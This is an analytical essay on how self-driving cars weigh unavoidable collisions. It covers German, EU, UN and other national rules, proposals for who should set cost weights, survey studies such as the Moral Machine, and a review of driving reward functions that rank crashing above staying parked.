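A legal interest is anything the law protects, such as life, health or property. Parliament left out the general ban on offsetting victims against one another, as Kirchmair notes, but it also didn't require cars to save the greater number. The section therefore doesn't settle whether a car should hit one person to avoid five.

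It also doesn't specify whether the priority for life is strict, so that even a one-in-a-billion risk of death would outweigh a wrecked car. The section's wording suggests it isn't, because the priority applies when the car can't avoid harming one interest or the other, and a risk that small hardly counts as unavoidable harm. On that reading, the manufacturer still has to decide how large a risk must be before the priority applies.

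The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), the transport ministry's ordinance on approving these cars, sets more detailed requirements. Parliament last amended it in May 2026. To avoid collisions, a car must recognise other road users, uninvolved people, animals and things around it. It must then weigh the risks to all the legal interests affected, predict how everything will move, and brake or swerve accordingly.

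This rules out the planner without categories. It also weakens the excuse of Company A, the invented firm whose software confused people with bins. The ordinance's standard is the state of the art, so a company with an unusually bad detector can't defend itself by citing that detector's poor results.

The ordinance does set one number that affects how cautiously a car drives. The car must assume that moving vehicles can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. The earlier example of responsibility-sensitive safety used 8 for the car in front, and using 10 would lengthen the safe following distance at 50 km/h from about 23 metres to 25.

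In case 1 of the running example, a pedestrian is in the lane and a bin is on the shoulder. An annex to the ordinance requires a car to avoid hitting a person if it can do so by emergency braking, or by a swerve that endangers neither its occupants nor anyone else. Braking alone can't save the pedestrian, so the car must swerve if hitting the bin at 35 km/h is safe for its occupants. If the bin were a concrete post, the swerve would endanger them and this duty would not apply. The car would then have to weigh the occupants' risk against the pedestrian's.

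The same annex limits how it may do that. When a car can't avoid endangering either its occupants' lives or other people's, it may not protect the other people less than its occupants. According to Kirchmair, the rule was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put their occupants first. Of the planners that Tolksdorf and colleagues compared, the rule bans the egoistic one and allows the collective one. It also seems to allow the altruistic one, since nothing in the rule stops a company from putting its passengers last.

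In Germany, manufacturers must give the Federal Motor Transport Authority access to software and algorithms on request, so a company can't easily keep its weights secret from the authorities. Manufacturers also need the agency's approval before using a changed version of an approved car.

### The European Union's version

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) applies to fully automated vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and to automated parking. Its rules on unavoidable danger closely resemble the German ones. The driving system may not weight people by personal characteristics when it can't avoid a risk to human life, and it may not rank the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of people inside.

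The regulation includes its general priority for human life in its requirements for ordinary driving, which also cover speed and the gap left for a cyclist. The drafters can't have meant this priority to be absolute, because it would then forbid a car to accept any risk to life for a shorter journey, and the same list requires the car to avoid disrupting traffic. They left manufacturers to decide how much delay a small reduction in risk is worth.

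The regulation adds that the system "should" take road users' vulnerability into account when it avoids or softens a collision. The surrounding rules mostly use "shall", so this is closer to advice. It is also hard to reconcile with the ban on using personal characteristics. A planner can presumably give a cyclist more weight than a driver, because the difference lies in how they travel. Children are more vulnerable than adults too, but giving a child more weight looks like ranking people by age. Wheelchair users are a harder case still, because the regulation lists them as a type of road user, alongside pedestrians and cyclists, but needing a wheelchair is also a fact about a person's body. A company can avoid the difficulty by giving every unprotected person the same weight.

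The ban also leaves unclear whether wearing a helmet is a personal characteristic, and whether a planner may discount the risk to someone who has broken a traffic rule, as the Munich planner was designed to do. It applies only when the system can't avoid a risk to someone's life, so a car may still slow down because it recognises a child.

In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission instead issued a non-binding recommendation to treat dilemmas as a limiting case of risk management. Under this approach, a company should first make sure that its cars distribute risk acceptably in everyday traffic, and the same principles should then determine what a car does in an unavoidable crash. This makes sense for planners that compare risks continuously, but any mistake in the everyday weights carries over into the crash.

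The regulation also requires a car that has been in a collision to aim to stop and to carry out a "minimal risk manoeuvre", which ends with it standing still in the safest possible place. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a woman along a San Francisco street was attempting a similar manoeuvre when it pulled out of traffic. The rule on accidents does not explicitly require a car to check whether somebody is underneath before it moves, although the general priority for human life is a strong reason to do so.

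The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set stricter rules for parking. A car parking itself may drive no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in its path. At such speeds, the Commission can reasonably demand that the car never face a choice between collisions. For other uses, a small-series scheme limits registrations to 1,500 a year for each type of vehicle.

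Even here, the manufacturer has a say in whom the car protects, because it must specify the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking system can detect and react to. One test places an object of that size in the car's path. Since pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults, a manufacturer that specifies too large an object could pass this test with a car that fails to stop for a toddler. The approval authority could prevent this if it noticed, because it sets the pass mark and can demand extra scenarios.

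### The United Nations regulation

In June 2026 a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before anyone can sell it. A parallel global technical regulation is for countries with other systems, such as the United States, which must write it into their own law before it is binding.

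Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by the end of January 2027.

Under the draft technical regulation quoted in the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and when the system can't avoid one, it "shall aim to mitigate its severity". The draft contains no numerical performance requirements.

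These two sentences don't clearly decide case 1. If severity means injury, as is surely intended, the car should hit the bin. If it means the force of the impact, the car should hit the pedestrian, as the planner without categories does. The ban on causing collisions has the same flaw as the fifth rule of responsibility-sensitive safety, since a car that swerves into a bin has caused a collision.

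Regulators will have to judge such matters case by case. Both UN texts rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on a company's safety management, its monitoring of cars in use and its safety case, according to meeting reports in *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that the car is safe. A company could explain its collision weights there, but it might not mention them if it argues from overall crash rates.

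According to the same reports, an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed in May 2026 that the definition of "other road user" include animals. Other experts noted that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, and some asked whether cars would have to respond to insects. The group agreed to return to the proposal in July, after the vote on the regulation. The approved text therefore treats a dog's movements as something a car may need to respond to, but does not settle how much the dog should count in a collision.

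### Britain, China and the United States

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN draft uses a competent and careful human driver as its benchmark. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to prepare a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

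This benchmark is a sensible test of a fleet's overall safety, but a poor guide to a single collision. A careful driver in case 1 would hit the bin if they had time to think, but many careful drivers would just brake if they had only half a second. A fleet could also meet the standard by crashing very rarely, even if it treated people and bins alike in those crashes. The Act doesn't rank potential victims, so any ranking would have to come from the principles or from the general duties of traffic law.

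China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It covers self-driving cars, whether or not they may need a human to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028. In January, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), China's representative at the UN talks had said the country's planned rules were based on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. Chinese manufacturers can therefore expect at least the general duty to make unavoidable collisions less severe.

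The United States took part in the UN talks and published the draft technical regulation for comment in the Federal Register. In its 2016 guidance, the federal road safety regulator went further on ethics, asking companies to consider how their cars resolve conflicts between safety, mobility and obeying the law. It dropped the subject from its 2017 guidance.

State rules for driverless cars mainly deal with permits, insurance and crash reports, but ordinary traffic law distinguishes people from things. Arizona, where the Uber test car killed a pedestrian, requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians on the road. That duty gives a company a good reason to weight hitting a pedestrian more heavily than hitting a bin, but it doesn't specify how much more.

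The main international standard on the subject, ISO 39003, published in 2023, doesn't set an order of priority either. It offers guidance on the ethical questions to consider when designing automated vehicles, but doesn't prescribe what the vehicles should decide.

### The running example under each set of rules

In case 2, where the bin is in the lane and the pedestrian is on the shoulder, every set of rules allows the car to brake and hit the bin, but the sets differ on what the car may do in case 1.

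The rules leave more gaps when the people or things in danger change. If a second pedestrian replaces the bin on the shoulder, the German and EU rules forbid the car to choose by age or gender. The duty to reduce harm then favours staying in the lane, where the impact is slower. If five people are in the lane and one is on the shoulder, none of these rules clearly settles whether the car should swerve, although German constitutional law probably counts against it. If a dog is in the lane and a bin is on the shoulder, a German car must recognise the dog and take its interests into account, but the manufacturer decides how much harder the car may hit the bin to spare the dog.

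| Rules | Who or what ranks higher | Rankings the rules ban | Case 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Human life above animals and property | By personal characteristics; occupants above people outside | Hits the bin, if that is safe for the passengers |
| European Union | Human life above other aims; vulnerable road users deserve extra consideration | By personal characteristics; occupants above people outside | Hits the bin |
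| UN draft | No explicit order; less severe collisions preferred | None in the general duties on collisions | Hits the bin if severity means injury |
| Britain | No order in the 2024 Act | None in the 2024 Act | Not settled |
| China | Probably as in the UN draft, with more detail | Not clear from the UN draft | Probably as in the UN draft |
| United States | No federal order; Arizona requires due care towards pedestrians | None specific to collision choices | Not settled federally; due care favours hitting the bin |

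## Who should set the costs the law leaves open

Even Germany's rules let the manufacturer decide how hard a car may hit a bin to spare a dog, and how long its passengers should wait to reduce a cyclist's risk. The Munich planner's designers also left its weights for society to agree on. The companies, the people who ride in the cars, the public and the regulators all have some claim to set these costs.

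### The companies that build the cars

A manufacturer knows its cars better than anyone else. Its engineers can simulate what a new weight does over a million journeys, and they know how often the perception module confuses a person with a bin. The company also has to pay for much of the harm its mistakes cause.

But Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, expect that manufacturers free to choose a fixed setting would face market pressure to favour passengers, because passengers choose which car to buy or rent.

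In October 2016, Christoph von Hugo, who managed driver-assistance and safety systems at Mercedes-Benz, told *Car and Driver* that if a car can definitely save one person, it should "at least save that one. Save the one in the car." Morris (2016), in *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders*, took this to mean that the cars would save their passengers even if pedestrians died.

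Von Hugo based his argument on what information the car has, and it has some merit. A car has good information about passengers strapped into its seats and much less about people on the pavement. But a planner that compares risks already allows for this. If swerving has a 10% chance of killing the passenger, and braking has somewhere between a 40% and an 80% chance of killing a pedestrian, the planner can rank the pedestrian's risk as higher without an exact figure.

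Daimler, the parent company, disowned the remark later that month, as Motor Authority's *Mercedes denies claims its self-driving cars will prioritize own occupants* reports. In the full statement, printed in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, Daimler said that the magazine had misquoted von Hugo, that neither programmers nor automated systems may weigh the value of human lives, and that it had made no decision in favour of passengers. It promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. This may have reassured pedestrians somewhat, but it left unclear what the cars would do. Jalopnik thinks carmakers have no good option, since favouring passengers sounds monstrous and favouring pedestrians puts off buyers.

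Robotaxi companies have mostly avoided the problem. The Zoox and Waymo documents from 2025 and 2026 discussed earlier cover overall safety but not whom the cars protect first. Koopman criticises this emphasis on total harm in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* He imagines a city where affluent robotaxi riders never die in crashes but the risk to poorer pedestrians triples. Total deaths could still fall, but the pedestrians would have good reason to object.

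### What liability rewards

The threat of being sued should make a company take people outside the car more seriously. US courts often judge whether somebody was careless with the Hand formula, which compares the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss:

B < P × L

If the precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent, a company that didn't take it may be liable.

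In *Towards Computational Foreseeability*, Kraus, Boggess and colleagues (2025) propose using this formula to decide which harms a driverless car should have foreseen. They work through two invented cases in which a child follows a ball into the road. In one, the car is speeding on a quiet street. In the other, it is keeping to the speed limit on a busy highway, where stopping abruptly would cause the vehicle behind to hit it.

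| | Quiet street | Busy highway |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of stopping abruptly | 28,000 | 1,878,000 |
| Expected loss from driving on | 1,162,965 | 868,190 |
| Could the company be liable? | Yes | No |

Kraus and colleagues count a death as a loss of 1,869,000. The burden on the highway is slightly higher, so the company would not be liable even if the car were certain to kill the child. Nearly all of this burden is the possible death or injury of the car's own passengers. Using the formula therefore requires the same weights as a cost function, and the formula doesn't supply them. It still gives a company a reason to choose numbers it could defend in court, because the test uses the values of a reasonable company, regardless of what the actual company believed.

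In case 1 of the running example, the car can brake and hit a pedestrian at 25 km/h or swerve and hit a bin at 35 km/h. Under the formula, it should clearly swerve. The US transport department values a crash that damages only property at $9,500 and a serious injury at $1,254,700. With the invented constants used earlier, the pedestrian has a 7% chance of a serious injury, which makes the expected cost about $88,000, so a company whose car hit the pedestrian would be hard to defend.

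The financial pressure is weaker than this suggests, because such cases are rare. If a fleet drove 200 million miles a year and met case 1 once every 100 million miles, the expected harm would be about $176,000 a year, which may be less than the cost of employing one engineer. Jury awards, recalls and bad publicity can cost far more, but these depend on somebody finding out why the car did what it did.

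That gives companies a reason not to write the weights down. In Robohub, the consultant Brad Templeton notes a theory that cars driven by neural networks have a "perverse advantage" in court. If nobody can explain why a car hit two people instead of one, an injured person will struggle to show that its developers were negligent. If the company has written an explicit cost function, the injured person's lawyers can examine it.

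### Letting riders choose

Contissa and colleagues would give the decision to the passenger. Their "ethical knob" has an altruistic setting that puts other people first, an impartial one that counts everyone equally, and an egoistic one that puts passengers first. A finer version turns continuously from 0 to 1. At position x, the passenger's life is weighted x and another person's 1 − x. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death and chooses the option with the lower result.

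At x = 0.6, the passenger counts for 1.5 times as much as someone outside the car. If swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian, swerving costs 0.30 and staying on course costs 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk is 70% instead, staying on course costs 0.28, so the car stays on course and hits the pedestrian. With equal weights, it would have swerved in this case too.

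This is attractive partly for legal reasons. A driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life can sometimes plead necessity. A programmer who builds the same choice into a car probably can't, because they were never in danger, but a passenger who set the knob might be able to. It would also suit manufacturers, who could leave much of the liability with their customers.

If a passenger turns the knob to 0.99, the car gives their life 99 times the weight of anyone else's. If swerving then has a 2% chance of killing the passenger and staying on course is certain to kill a pedestrian, swerving costs 0.0198 and staying on course costs 0.01. The car therefore stays on course and kills the pedestrian, although swerving would most likely have killed nobody. Contissa and colleagues want insurers to charge more for selfish settings and the law to limit them. They also cite Lin's *Here's a Terrible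 Idea* (2014) for the point that a manufacturer would be liable if its knob allowed an illegal choice. German and EU rules already exclude the half of the range that favors the passenger.

The knob also affects fewer decisions than it seems to. Suppose that in case 1 the faster collision with the bin gives the passenger a 0.1% chance of a serious injury, compared with the pedestrian's 7%. If the knob's weights applied to injuries as well as deaths, the car would hit the pedestrian only at settings above 0.986. When the passenger isn't at risk, the setting makes no difference, and Contissa and colleagues would have the car minimise deaths. Somebody else still has to decide how much dogs, parked cars and delays count.

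*Ethical Considerations for a Decision Making System for Autonomous Vehicles* (Millan-Blanquel, Veres and Purshouse, 2020) proposes letting riders choose among six ethical theories, within limits set by law. If no manoeuvre is safe, the car picks the one that satisfies the most constraints, counting both the rider's preferences and the legal requirements. Taken literally, this rule would let the car break one legal requirement to satisfy two of the rider's preferences.

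### Why free choice can leave everyone worse off

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argued in 2017 that personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which everyone does what is best for themselves and everyone ends up worse off. Pan (2022) summarises their example in *Autonomous cars*. Three people travel in two cars, one alone and two together, and each person is equally likely to have any of the three places. The cars then face a collision in which the people in one of them must die.

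If both cars minimise deaths, the person riding alone dies. If both protect their own passengers, who dies depends on which car controls the collision. If each car is equally likely to control it, one person dies half the time and two die the other half, an average of 1.5 deaths. A person who doesn't know which of the three passengers they will be faces a one in three risk of death when the cars minimise deaths, and one in two when they protect their own passengers.

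The trouble starts when somebody can pick a setting privately. Gogoll and Müller call her Johanna. Working out the mixed cases on the same assumptions gives her these risks of death in each dilemma:

| | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own passengers |
|---|---|---|
| Johanna minimises deaths | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Johanna protects her own car | 1/6 | 1/2 |

A passenger's setting matters only when she is alone and her car determines the outcome, which happens one time in six. In that case the selfish setting saves her, whatever settings other people have chosen. Everyone else can reason the same way, so they all choose the selfish setting and each has a 1/2 chance of dying, instead of 1/3 if every car minimised harm. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should require every car to minimise harm to everyone affected.

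The example shows that a selfish setting can be tempting and still bad for everybody. It is a weaker case for this mandatory setting, because it assumes that people are equally likely to be in each position. Under the mandatory rule, somebody who always rides alone would die in every one of these dilemmas, compared with half of them under selfish settings, while somebody who always shares a car would never die. So solo commuters would have a reason to vote against the rule. The example also leaves out people who never ride in cars.

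Bracanović, in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects both settings chosen by riders and settings imposed by the state. He argues that a selfish rider uses other people merely as a means of survival, and that a state that sacrifices a few people to save more does the same. He also predicts that a mandatory rule would frighten people. He compares such a rule to the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time.

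The comparison fits a car that swerves onto the pavement and kills somebody who was in no danger, but it fits much less well when the car is already heading for everyone involved. Bracanović wants cars to have no rules for choosing one human life over another. Like the principled refusals discussed earlier, this position still allows a car to hit a bin to spare a person.

### What people approve of and what they would buy

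If neither companies nor riders can be trusted to be fair to people outside the car, it seems natural to ask everybody. The best-known attempt, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan's "The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles" (2016), found that individual people held conflicting views. Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reproduces the paper with notes. The researchers ran six online surveys in 2015 with 1,928 US residents, paying each 25 cents.

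In the first survey, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval depended on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. In the second survey, with 451 participants, only 23% approved when it would save one.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a relative. They still leaned towards sacrificing the passengers as the moral choice. But when they rated how likely they were to buy each car on a scale up to 100, the median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the buyer and a family member to save more people. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points between programs. The program that would sacrifice the car's own passengers got a median of 50 points for being moral and 50 for use in other people's cars, but 33 for a car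 they would buy themselves.

A law could remove the temptation to buy a car that puts its passengers first, but participants didn't want such a law. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice of passengers stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even when it would save ten people. In the sixth, 393 people rated their likelihood of buying a driverless car. The median rating was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that a law requiring cars to minimise deaths could cause more deaths than it prevented, by delaying a safer technology.

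Rough numbers support the warning. About 40,000 people a year die on US roads. Suppose driverless cars would prevent half of those deaths if everybody used them, and suppose the law saved five lives in each of the 30 dilemmas a year that Templeton guesses would occur. The law would then save 150 lives a year, and a drop of less than 1% in the use of the cars would cancel out that gain.

Whether the law would put people off is much less certain. Participants had just imagined their own car killing them, which people don't normally do when they buy a car or order a robotaxi. They weren't a representative sample, and Bonnefon and colleagues accept that opinion could change. The scenarios also involved certain death, whereas a car's planner works with probabilities. In a representative German survey, Krügel and a co-author used interactive pictures of traffic to ask how a car should divide risk.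 Participants would accept some risk themselves to benefit other road users, which suggests that the conflict is milder when a car is choosing its lane position than when someone is certain to die. The Swedish survey described earlier can't settle the matter, because its questions were about what a car should do, not what people would buy.

### Forty million answers

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad and colleagues, 2018) asked the same kind of question on a far larger scale. The researchers built an online game in which visitors choose which group a driverless car with failed brakes will kill. They collected about 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. They argued that no simple principle could settle such dilemmas, and that Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the model for Gerdes and Thornton's ranking, were a storytelling device.

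The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. Most players also preferred to spare law-abiding people over jaywalkers, according to the World Economic Forum (2018). The researchers used the answers to sort countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. The Eastern cluster included many East Asian countries, and the Southern cluster was made up of Latin America and countries with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster.

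PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians?* points out that some of these preferences conflict with the German ethics commission's ban on distinguishing people by age. It adds that players knew exactly who would die, information a car never has. Players also couldn't choose between a 2% risk to one group and a 3% risk to another, so the game shows little about the constant small shifts of risk that Azim Shariff, one of the researchers, stressed to Inside Science.

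A more damaging criticism is that the game created some of the preferences it recorded. Players had to pick a victim and couldn't ask the car to treat both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added that option and found that people overwhelmingly wanted equal treatment. According to their figures, as cited in Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025), the share who would spare people of higher status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted the car to ignore age. But 53.1% still preferred to spare people who obeyed the rules.

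The Moral Machine team replied that the new option's wording made anyone who chose it look good. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less positive wording, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions. But even adding 27 points to the 12.7% who favoured people of higher status would leave them in the minority.

In a 2025 book, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants in Bigman and Gray's study preferred to save more lives and 17.9% chose equal treatment. Hölzer read the study's supplementary data and thinks the two figures are swapped. If he is right, one of the book's main conclusions, that most people want to protect the larger group, loses much of its support.

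### From votes to weights

In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the answers of 1.3 million Moral Machine players to estimate each player's preferences, combined these into a single model, and used it to decide dilemmas that no player had seen. This method removes the need to write a ranking, but somebody still has to choose how to combine the preferences.

The choice between the average and the median can make a large difference. Suppose three voters think that hitting a pedestrian is 10, 100 and 10,000 times as bad as hitting a bin. The average is 3,370 and the median is 100. In the running example, a car using the median would swerve into the bin once the chance that the object in its lane was a person reached about 1%. A car using the average would swerve at about 0.03%. Averaging also gives the third voter nearly all the influence, and it lets any voter gain influence by naming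 a bigger number.

A deeper objection is that a survey measures what people think, not whether they are right. Bracanović compares the question to capital punishment, where a referendum could settle the law but not the ethics. He is right, but a vote by engineers couldn't settle the ethics either. People who share the road with these cars have a claim to be heard because they bear the risk, even when their opinions are no better than anyone else's.

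Paulo and Kirchmair adapt a method called collective reflective equilibrium in practice, which gives a policy more support the better it fits both public preferences and serious moral theories. Where these disagree, they use human rights to decide. On age, for instance, the surveys conflict, utilitarians would favour the young, and Kantians would refuse to distinguish by age. Human rights law forbids discrimination, so under their method the car should ignore age.

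Hölzer likes the approach but complains that it doesn't explain how to balance the two sides, and that human rights may rule out some policies without settling which of the rest to choose. Both problems are serious for a cost function. Under every part of the method, the car should hit the bin in case 1, but an engineer couldn't use any of them to decide whether a pedestrian should count for 100 bins or 1,000.

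### Panels and regulators

Templeton would have a panel appointed by driving regulators decide hard cases. Developers would submit unclear questions, perhaps with suggested answers, and would be free of responsibility if they followed the ruling. The panel would include technical experts and have to consider how much a ruling might delay the cars. It would answer in terms a car can use, for example by specifying what to do when the software is 80% sure that a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet.

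He expects the panel to be most useful for everyday questions. May a car go 10 mph over the limit if 80% of the traffic does? How long may it hold up oncoming drivers while it turns round? If drivers keep cutting in, may it gently bump one in a hundred of them so that they stop taking advantage of it? Companies need answers now, and the answers affect far more people than any dilemma does.

The immunity is the weak point, because a company that is safe from lawsuits once it follows a ruling has less reason to tell the panel when the ruling turns out badly. The protection should probably lapse when new evidence appears. Templeton himself acknowledges that engineers can't program a ruling directly into a neural network. They can only train the network on examples and test what it has learned.

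Regulators can also set limits without choosing weights. Koopman thinks any single weighted score is a mistake, because it lets safety gains for one group offset harm to another. He would require a fleet to pass several tests, including that it cause no more overall harm than human drivers do and that it not substantially increase the risk to any identifiable group. This would protect pedestrians from the worst trade-offs. A regulator would still have to define "substantial", and the company would still choose the weights within those limits.

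Hölzer prefers the simpler rule of braking by default until cars can reliably judge the risks of swerving. He wrote his article as a doctoral candidate, but he works on the ethics of automated driving for Mercedes-Benz, and a braking rule would spare manufacturers many difficult choices. He cites the UN regulation on lane-keeping systems, which, among other conditions, lets a car swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users. If swerving must be at least as safe for each group separately, the car in case 1 would have to hit the pedestrian, because hitting the bin at a higher speed is slightly riskier for its passengers.

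### Publishing the weights

There is a good case for making companies publish the weights, whoever sets them. Pedestrians can't object to a trade-off they don't know about, and regulators can't easily compare two companies that both say only that their priority is safety. Publication would also expose accidental absurdities, like the trade-off between pedestrians and missed turns in the Google patent.

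Companies would object to publishing their weights because rivals could copy their work and pedestrians might learn to exploit the cars. The second worry seems exaggerated, since people can already see that driverless cars stop for them. A better objection is that a weight means little without its confidence threshold, and an end-to-end system may have no such weight to publish.

Companies could instead publish the trade-offs their cars make, such as how much extra risk to a cyclist a car accepts to save its passenger a minute, or how likely it must be that an object is a person before the car hits something else to avoid it. Those figures would make sense for any kind of software, and people outside the company could argue about them. If only one company published them, it would be giving evidence to anyone who sued it, so few are likely to volunteer. A legal requirement to publish would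 put every company in the same position.

### Who sets them now

In practice, the companies set these costs, and often no single person in a company decides them. One team writes the penalties, another picks the confidence threshold, and a third chooses which recorded journeys to train on. Regulators mostly hear about a priority after it has caused a problem. In Waymo's 2026 recall over construction zones, the company chose the new order of priority, then described the change to the US safety regulator without giving a number.

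## Checking what a system's costs imply

Even when a company doesn't publish its weights, engineers and outsiders can often work them out. If a system has a written formula, they can calculate which outcomes it ranks higher. If it has none, they can test the system in chosen scenarios and record where it steers. They can also use crash records, though these are a poorer source.

Most published formulas come from research on reinforcement learning, which uses reward functions. A reward function is a cost function with the signs reversed, so the software maximizes the total instead of minimizing it.

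### Two trips with an obvious order

Most people can say which of two trips is better, though few could say how many points a car should lose for a collision. Knox and colleagues therefore test reward functions by comparing two trips, one in which a car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it stays parked. Anyone responsible for the car would rather leave it parked than send it out to a certain crash, so a reward function that gives more points to the trip with the crash has a serious flaw.

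Suppose finishing a trip earns 1 point, spread evenly over the distance, and a crash subtracts C points. A trip that ends in a crash halfway then earns 0.5 − C, while staying parked earns 0. To pass the test, the reward function must score staying parked above crashing, so C must be more than 0.5.

Penalties for delay can cause the same kind of failure. One function that Knox and colleagues examined subtracts 1 point for every second on the road and 10 for a collision, which also ends the run. A car stuck behind an obstacle therefore loses more points by waiting eleven seconds than by hitting it immediately.

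### The indifference point

A penalty of 0.6 would pass this test and still be far too low. The second test adds a successful trip and finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. If a share p of trips succeed and the rest end in a crash halfway, the two are equal when

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (0.5 − C) = 0

which gives p / (1 − p) = C − 0.5. That is the number of successful trips for each crash. The car also covers half a trip before it crashes, so the total distance per crash is

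(C − 0.5 + 0.5) × trip length = C × trip length

If trips are 10 km long and the designers will accept no more than one crash per 500,000 km, C has to be 50,000. With a C of 10, the function would favour driving even if the car crashed every 100 km.

A penalty of 50,000 against a reward of 1 looks more reasonable when converted to money. If a trip is worth $20, the penalty puts the cost of a crash at $1 million. Under the US transport department's values for grant applications, C would be 475 for a crash that damages only property, about 63,000 for an incapacitating injury and 660,000 for a death, so no single collision penalty can be right for all three.

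The indifference point is the worst crash rate at which driving is still worthwhile, so it isn't a target. At $20 a trip, a C of 660,000 allows one death every 6.6 million km. US traffic has about one every 135 million km, so by these values driving would still be better than staying parked if it were twenty times as deadly. Software maximising the same reward would drive more safely wherever the added safety was worth more than the delay.

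Knox and colleagues estimate society's indifference point from two groups of drivers. The United States lets 16- and 17-year-olds drive but forbids anyone to drive drunk. The acceptable crash rate is therefore probably between that of sober teenagers and that of drunk teenagers. They estimate that the drunk teenagers' rate is 37 times as high.

### What published rewards implied

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, nine of which gave enough information for these tests. Seven of the nine reward functions scored the crash higher than staying parked, although one of these was for a racing game, where road-safety standards don't apply. The other two passed the first test, but neither required a car to be as safe as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. Even the stricter of the two would have allowed a car to crash 2,000 times as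 often as such a driver.

The less strict one was for crossing junctions. It gives 1 point for getting across and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A car that waits until the 20-second limit loses 1 point. By a rough calculation that ignores crossing time, a car that crashes once for every four or five successful crossings scores about the same on average as one that waits.

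The stricter one belongs to LeTS-Drive, a 2019 project on driving through crowds. Its penalty for hitting a pedestrian or a static obstacle is

1,000 × (v² + 0.5)

where v is the speed in metres per second. This is nearly the formula of the planner without categories in the running example. In case 1, the penalty is about 48,700 for braking and hitting the pedestrian and 95,000 for swerving into the bin, so a car that minimised it would hit the pedestrian.

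Giving obstacles different penalties doesn't guarantee a better result, because other terms can outweigh the difference. A third function, from a 2018 system called CIRL, takes away 100 points for hitting a pedestrian or vehicle, 50 for hitting anything else, such as a pole, and another 100 for touching the pavement. If the bin in case 1 stood on a pavement, the car would lose at least 150 points by hitting it, so it would score higher by hitting the pedestrian, even though the collision penalties alone favour hitting the bin.

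Counting the same harm twice can have a similar effect. Knox and colleagues warn against penalising both collisions and repair costs, because both include damage to the car. Suppose any collision costs 100, and repairs add 40 after hitting a concrete post but 5 after hitting a pedestrian. Hitting the post then costs 140 and hitting the pedestrian 105, so the system ranks hitting the post as worse, although nobody intended that.

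At least 13 of the 19 papers also included rewards or penalties for driving habits instead of results. One included a penalty for changing lanes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

These numbers mostly came from trial and error. All eight teams that described their method to Knox and colleagues adjusted the function until the software learned to drive acceptably. This can produce decent driving in the simulator, but it means nobody chose the crash penalty as a judgement of how bad a crash is. It also fits the penalty to one learning method and one length of training, and its effects under others are unknown.

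Low penalties have a practical purpose. Early in training the software crashes constantly, so too high a penalty may teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a low penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. That seems sensible, though they leave it to others to show that it works.

### Whether newer rewards do better

In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) looked for ways to validate a reward function and found only the manual checks by Knox and colleagues. Most of the functions they reviewed added up terms for safety, progress and comfort. They cited only two in which the penalty varied with who or what the car hit.

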